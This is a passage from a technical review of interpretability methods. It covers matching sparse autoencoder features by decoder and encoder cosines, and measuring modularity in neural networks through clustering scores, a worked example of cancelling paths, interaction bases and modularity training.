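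The paper's other argument is stronger. If two features had identical encoders, they would always be active together, and training could lower the sparsity penalty by merging them into one feature that adds both vectors. The usual training objective does not discourage two features from having similar decoder directions, so that kind of redundancy can survive. Some evidence also links decoder directions to meaning. Pairs of features with higher decoder cosine similarity tended to have more similar written explanations, though the rank correlation was only moderate, at 0.42.

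One pair of features in Pythia-160M had a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of only 0.21. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but were active together only seven times. When the researchers added the same amount of each direction separately to the model's activations, the average score of the word "aim" rose by 0.56 with one and 0.61 with the other. The researchers regard the two features as fragments of a single concept. Their effects are similar, but someone who wants to know when the model produces that effect would still need both features.

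A formula from Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, shows how much a decoder cosine leaves out. Suppose two features have decoder directions *d* and *d*′ of length 1. Let *ρ* be the cosine between their lists of activations over many tokens, and *r* the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. The squared difference between what the two features add, relative to the squared size of what the first one adds, is

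$$1 + r^2 - 2r\rho\cos(d,d').$$

With a decoder cosine of 0.95 and equally long lists, the difference is 0.10 if the activations are proportional (*ρ* = 1) and 1.05 if *ρ* is 0.5. When *ρ* is 0.5, ablating the second feature instead of the first would be a worse approximation than ablating nothing, which gives a difference of 1.

Li tested this on image models by comparing SAEs from different training runs. As a check, Li copied the SAEs and shuffled the encoder directions among the features, but left the decoders unchanged. Every matched pair still had a decoder cosine of 1, but ablating one feature did not have nearly the same effect as ablating the other in any of 640 pairs. For ordinary matched pairs, a rule requiring high cosines for both the decoder and the encoder correctly predicted the ablation outcome at least 96% of the time.

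### Matching a known feature

Bal's toy model allows a more direct comparison of cosine and causal effect because its true features are known. In its headline claim, the paper wrongly states that up to 77% of the features "recovered" with a cosine of at least 0.90 are causally inert, meaning that the matched SAE entry is never active when the feature is present. The 77% comes from a poorly performing SAE in which 17 of the 22 total matches were inert, but Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having a cosine above 0.90.

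In a rerun, 3 of the 18 features recovered in the poor SAE had inert matches. Like the two described earlier in a good SAE, these arose because the matching ignored the cosine's sign. Among the active matches, those with a higher cosine tended to have ablation effects more specific to the intended feature. The correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of this specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one, so the cosine was less reliable in the poor SAE, which most needed checking.

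## Neural networks treated as graphs of neurons

Researchers can represent all of a network's connections as a graph instead of testing links between features one at a time. The graph usually has one node for each neuron and one edge for each weight. A module is then a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. If a trained network had clear modules, researchers could study each module separately or remove one that did something unwanted.

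The idea that neural networks contain modules comes partly from neuroscience, where damage to one region of the brain often impairs a particular skill. But long connections in a brain take more material and energy than short ones, which favours local modules. Most artificial layers connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, with no penalty for length. The graph also depends on the basis, because it has one node per coordinate. Rewriting a hidden layer in new coordinates can create or destroy modules without changing any output.

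### Two scores for a grouping

Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the strength of the edge between nodes *i* and *j*. The degree *k*ᵢ of a node is the total strength of its edges, and *m* is the total strength of all edges in the graph. Newman's Q score for a division into modules is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right) \delta(c_i, c_j),$$

where *δ* is 1 if the two nodes are in the same module and 0 otherwise. This is the share of edge strength inside modules, minus the share to expect if the edges joined nodes at random while every node kept its degree. A score of 0 is no better than chance. Two equal halves with no edges between them score 1 − ½ = 0.5.

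The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures what crosses between modules *X*₁ to *X*ₖ:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{strength of edges leaving } X_i}{\text{sum of degrees in } X_i}.$$

A lower n-cut is better, and an n-cut of 0 means that no connections run between modules. Dividing the n-cut by *k* gives the average share of a module's connections that lead outside it.

### Clusters in image classifiers

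Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in image classifiers. The strength of each edge was the absolute value of the weight, so weights of 2 and −2 produced the same edge. They left out the biases, the constants that a network adds to each neuron's input. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, they used whole channels as nodes, and the strength of the edge between two channels was the sum of the absolute values in the filter connecting them.

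Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so they used spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to place each neuron at a point in space, with strongly connected neurons close together, and then groups nearby points. They divided each network into 12 clusters.

Even random weights form some clusters if a few weights are much larger than the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled copies too. The table shows some of their averages over five training runs. Dropout silences random neurons during training, and pruning deletes small weights, here until 90% were gone.

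| Network and training | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
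| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |

The results depend on the training method. Even in the second row, about 70% of a cluster's connections lead outside it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and about 86% before training. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

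Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but some of the differences were tiny. Inception-V3 had an n-cut of 2.91 and its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its clustering comes from the architecture.

Two experiments suggest that the clusters are related to what a network learns. In the first, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could do much of this by processing the halves separately. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. In the second, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. The n-cuts were then 8.92 and 9.04.

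In the other experiment, the images and labels were random. Networks that memorised a small random set were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but networks that couldn't learn the labels of a larger set were not. A third experiment didn't support the idea that different regions of a network handle different kinds of image. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either set alone.

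### Do the clusters have separate jobs?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues built some graphs from the absolute values of weights and others from squared correlations between activations, so both kinds of graph discard signs. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

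One test measured how much accuracy a network lost when a group of its neurons was silenced. In VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, silencing a cluster from the weight graph typically did about one and a half times as much damage as silencing a random group. In the smaller VGG network for CIFAR-10, silencing a cluster typically did only about half as much damage as silencing a random group, although an unusually large number of clusters still ranked among the most damaging groups.

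In another test, the researchers generated an image for each group of neurons to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, clusters responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related things. But the clusters did not specialise in particular classes of image, and the method doesn't show what a cluster does.

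Clusters from the weight graph did about as well as those from activations. This favours the weight graph, since building it requires no data. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) later combined the two lines of work and concluded that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialised.

### A network whose cross paths cancel

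Discarding the signs can hide a perfect division of labour. Take a network with two inputs, two linear hidden units and two outputs:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad y_1 = h_1 + h_2, \quad y_2 = h_1 - h_2.$$

Every weight is 1 or −1, so all eight edges have strength 1. The natural grouping puts *x*₁, *h*₁ and *y*₁ in one module and *x*₂, *h*₂ and *y*₂ in the other. The degrees in each module add up to 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, and four edges cross between the modules, so

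$$\text{n-cut} = \tfrac{4}{8} + \tfrac{4}{8} = 1, \qquad Q = \tfrac{4}{8} - \left(\tfrac{8}{16}\right)^2 - \left(\tfrac{8}{16}\right)^2 = 0.$$

No other division into two groups gets a better score on either measure. By these scores, the network has no modules at all. But substituting the hidden units into the outputs gives

$$y_1 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1, \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2.$$

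There are two paths from *x*₂ to *y*₁. The path through *h*₁ contributes +*x*₂ and the path through *h*₂ contributes −*x*₂, so *x*₂ has no effect on *y*₁. The two halves of the computation are separate.

The two halves of the network also look separate in the basis *g*₁ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 and *g*₂ = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2. In this basis, *g*₁ = *x*₁, *g*₂ = *x*₂, *y*₁ = 2*g*₁ and *y*₂ = 2*g*₂, so no edge joins the two halves. If every weight between the original neurons is instead 1, both outputs mix both inputs, but the graph of neurons is identical to the first network's.

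| Network | Outputs | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 2*x*₁ and 2*x*₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Same network, new hidden coordinates | 2*x*₁ and 2*x*₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Original neurons, all weights positive | both 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | 1 | 0 |

This kind of cancellation, between paths rather than active features, also happens in trained networks. For example, the two inputs from text position to the feature for line breaks in code almost cancelled.

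Ordinary weight decay wouldn't push training towards the coordinates in which the modules are visible, at least in this example. If we rescale the new coordinates so that all four remaining weights are √2, the squared weights add up to 8 in both versions. An L1 penalty would favour the separated version, whose absolute weights add up to 5.7 instead of 8. In Filan and colleagues' unpruned digit networks, an L1 penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 9.06, but the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell further, to 6.50.

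### Biases and rescaling

The cancellation in the example is exact because the hidden units are linear. With ReLU hidden units, the input (0.5, 0) gives *y*₁ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but (0.5, 1) gives 1.5 + 0 = 1.5, so *x*₂ now affects *y*₁. However, if the inputs always lie between −1 and 1 and each hidden unit has a bias of 2, the ReLUs never receive a negative number and so change nothing. With a bias of −4 on *y*₁, the outputs are again 2*x*₁ and 2*x*₂.

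The two ReLU networks have the same weights, and only their biases determine whether the inputs mix. A graph that omits biases is therefore the same for both. In such a graph, a neuron whose bias is so negative that it never becomes active still counts as fully connected.

Neuron scale is another problem. Filan and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling ReLU neurons can lower the n-cut without changing the outputs or making the network more modular "in any real sense". They therefore fix the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights when they train networks to be clusterable.

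### Shared inputs and communication

Using activations instead of weights takes biases and signs into account, but neurons can be correlated without passing information to each other. For example, a network might use one set of neurons to count umbrellas in photographs and a separate set to count puddles. Umbrellas and puddles are both common in rainy scenes, so the two sets will have correlated activations even if neither affects the other.

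Subtracting the information both neurons share with the input would not correct for this, because every activation is a fixed function of the input. Once the input is known, no neuron provides any further information, even one that contributes half of the next neuron's activation.

An intervention can distinguish the two cases. First run the network normally and record how often neuron *B* takes each value. Then run it again, set *B* to values drawn from that distribution regardless of the input, and record how neuron *C* responds. The information passed from *B* to *C* is

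$$I = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\, P(c \mid \text{do}(b)) \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid \text{do}(b))}{P(c)},$$

where do(*b*) means setting *B* to *b*, and *P*(*c*) is the distribution of *C* over all these interventions. If *B* and *C* both copy the same coin toss from the input, they share one bit of information, but setting *B* doesn't change *C*, so *I* is 0. If *C* copies *B*, *I* is one bit.

The argument for this measure is intuitive and rests on simple cases like these. Finding modules with it would also mean repeating the interventions for many possible groupings, which would take a lot of compute in a large network. The measure also doesn't solve the problem of choosing the units. In the linear example, setting *x*₂ at random correctly leaves *y*₁ unchanged. But setting *h*₁ at random changes both outputs, so the hidden layer still looks entangled when its neurons are the nodes.

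### Directions as nodes

*Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) replaces neurons with directions computed from the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as *W* = *USV*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are orthogonal input directions, the columns of *U* are the corresponding output directions, and *S* contains the factors by which *W* stretches each input direction. Each matched pair of input and output directions becomes a node. The edge between two nodes in successive layers is weighted by the squared cosine between the earlier node's output direction and the later node's input direction. For random directions in *n* dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/*n*.

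In one experiment, a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons was trained to recognise digits. Strong connections appeared among the nodes with large stretching factors, while the other connections looked random. Removing the nodes outside the strongly connected block changed the accuracy by no more than about 1%, which is within chance fluctuations. However, the graph leaves out the nonlinear functions, so it would be the same for a different network whose ReLUs acted along rotated axes.

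Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also take account of the data and the effect on the output. Their interaction basis starts from two matrices for each layer:

$$G = \text{average of } h h^\top, \qquad M = \text{average of } \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h} \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top}.$$

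*G* describes how the activations *h* vary, and *M* describes how strongly each direction affects the outputs *f*ₖ. Whitening the activations turns *G* into the identity matrix, and the axes are then rotated onto the eigenvectors of *M*. The resulting basis leaves out directions that are never active or never affect the output. Applying any invertible matrix to the layer beforehand leads to the same basis, apart from reflections, unless *M* has repeated eigenvalues after whitening. In a linear network, each new coordinate connects to only one coordinate in the next layer.

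The linear example is an exception for both methods because its two hidden directions matter equally, so a rotated pair of axes fits the definitions just as well. Doubling the weights from *x*₁ and the weights into *y*₁ makes one direction matter more. Both methods then find the separate halves, although the interaction basis does so only for suitable data, such as uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and zero mean.

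The theory also covers groups of ReLU neurons that are always active on the same inputs, as in the version with biases of 2. One can change the coordinates of the whole group without affecting the nonlinear function.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose finding modules in the new graph by minimising the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths between groups. They measure each connection relative to a cutoff below which it has no noticeable effect. If the cutoff is 0.01, two connections of 0.1 count as much as one connection of 1, because log 10 + log 10 = log 100. They base the formula on an argument that when modules are weakly connected, a network's weights can change in more ways without changing its outputs, which should make training more likely to find such networks. They caution that other effects could outweigh this one.

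### How the interaction basis performed

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that needs less computation because it considers effects on the next layer instead of the final output. They estimated each connection with integrated gradients and took the root mean square over the data, so that positive effects on some inputs didn't cancel negative effects on others. They compared the result with principal components, so the experiments don't show whether it improves on neurons.

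The method worked well in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. It needed only 25 connections between each pair of layers to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, and principal components always needed more. One direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles, and in the last layer it did so nearly as well as the network's output. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category (animal or vehicle), accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Setting it this way gives the network part of the answer, so accuracy should rise if the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, as the researchers suspect.

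The researchers tested the new basis on five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. It had sparser connections than principal components across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP layer in only three. In one model, its modules roughly matched the different frequencies used in the calculation. The researchers had picked this model as the simplest and tuned the clustering for it, and they did not reliably find such clear modules in the other four.

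In GPT-2, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in a layer while raising the loss by no more than 0.1, but this was true of both bases. The first four directions tracked position in the text, and most of the others they inspected had no clear meaning. They found no evidence of modules, and they suspect that the method fails in language models because a basis has too few directions to represent features in superposition.

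### Dividing the weights, or grouping by activity

Another option is to divide up the weights. In the linear example, one part could contain the weights from *x*₁ to both hidden neurons and from both hidden neurons to *y*₁, and the other could contain the corresponding weights for *x*₂ and *y*₂. Both parts use both neurons, but they don't interact, because *x*₁ moves the hidden activations along (1, 1) and *y*₂ depends only on their position along (1, −1). Parameter decomposition methods look for parts like these. The parts have to add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

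Functional methods keep the neurons but group them by what they do. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) cite Lange, Rolnick and Kording, along with Hod and colleagues, for clustering neurons by the correlations between their activations. They also try their own version, which uses the cosine similarity between the gradients of different weights during training, on the reasoning that weights that change together probably belong to the same computation. On CIFAR-10, this produced slightly better clusters than clustering by the weights themselves.

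Correlations partly reveal the structure of the linear example. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the squared correlation is 1 between *x*₁ and *y*₁, 0 between *x*₁ and *y*₂, and 0.5 between either hidden unit and any input or output. With these values as edges, the natural grouping has an n-cut of 0.67 and a Q of 0.17, compared with 1 and 0 when the weights are used as edges. The improvement comes entirely from the direct edges between inputs and outputs, and each hidden unit is still connected equally to both modules. If the inputs had a correlation of 0.8, the graph would also gain an edge of 0.64 between *y*₁ and *y*₂, although the network would still compute them separately.

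### Training networks to have modules

A low cut in the weight graph is better evidence about whether two groups of neurons interact than a high cut is. If no edges cross between the groups, nothing can pass from one to the other, but many edges may cross while the effects of their paths cancel. The graph is therefore more useful for building modular networks than for judging whether ordinary networks are modular.

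Golechha and colleagues measure clusterability by

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}.$$

With two clusters, *C* was about 0.6 in a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. Training was then changed to reward high values of *C*. Because training can move the weights to fit any grouping, each layer was divided into four equal blocks in advance. Trained this way, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly, and every part of it became completely clusterable.

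Filan and colleagues had found an even simpler way to make fully connected networks more clusterable. They assigned the neurons to random groups and weakened the weights between groups before training. After training and pruning, networks trained on digits had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of the usual 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. The task therefore doesn't determine how clusterable a network is, and a high n-cut in an ordinary network doesn't show that the task requires entangled neurons. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks.

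Separate clusters don't necessarily have recognisable functions. In Golechha and colleagues' modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the clusters of an ordinary network also specialised in classes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually couldn't make the correct prediction, whether or not the model was trained for modularity. Golechha and colleagues had separated only the MLP weights in these models, so information could still pass between clusters through the attention layers.

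The main benefit was smaller circuits on CIFAR-10, which leave researchers with fewer neurons to search when they want to explain a particular behaviour.

### Declaring the graph in advance

Researchers must make many choices before computing a modularity score, and each can change the result. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues that unless researchers state these choices, claims about a transformer's graph "mainly report preprocessing choices". It proposes a contract that specifies the nodes, how effects become edges, how signs are treated, the prompts, the random baseline (or null model), and the behaviour the graph should predict. The baseline should preserve layer order, connection density and node degrees.

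The proposal also includes criteria for failure. For example, a claim about functional modules fails if the modules do no better than chance at matching independently labelled functions, such as copying text or refusing a request. The paper reports no experiments, so the usefulness of these criteria is still untested.

Stating that absolute values were used doesn't recover the signs. The paper also allows separate graphs for positive and negative effects, but these wouldn't reveal the modules in the linear example either, because the positive weights alone connect both inputs to both outputs through *h*₁. The cancellation occurs between whole paths, and a graph of single edges doesn't record it.

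The requirement to predict behaviour is more useful here. Someone who defined a graph with the neurons as nodes and the absolute weights as edges would predict that changing *x*₂ changes *y*₁, but running the network would show that it doesn't.
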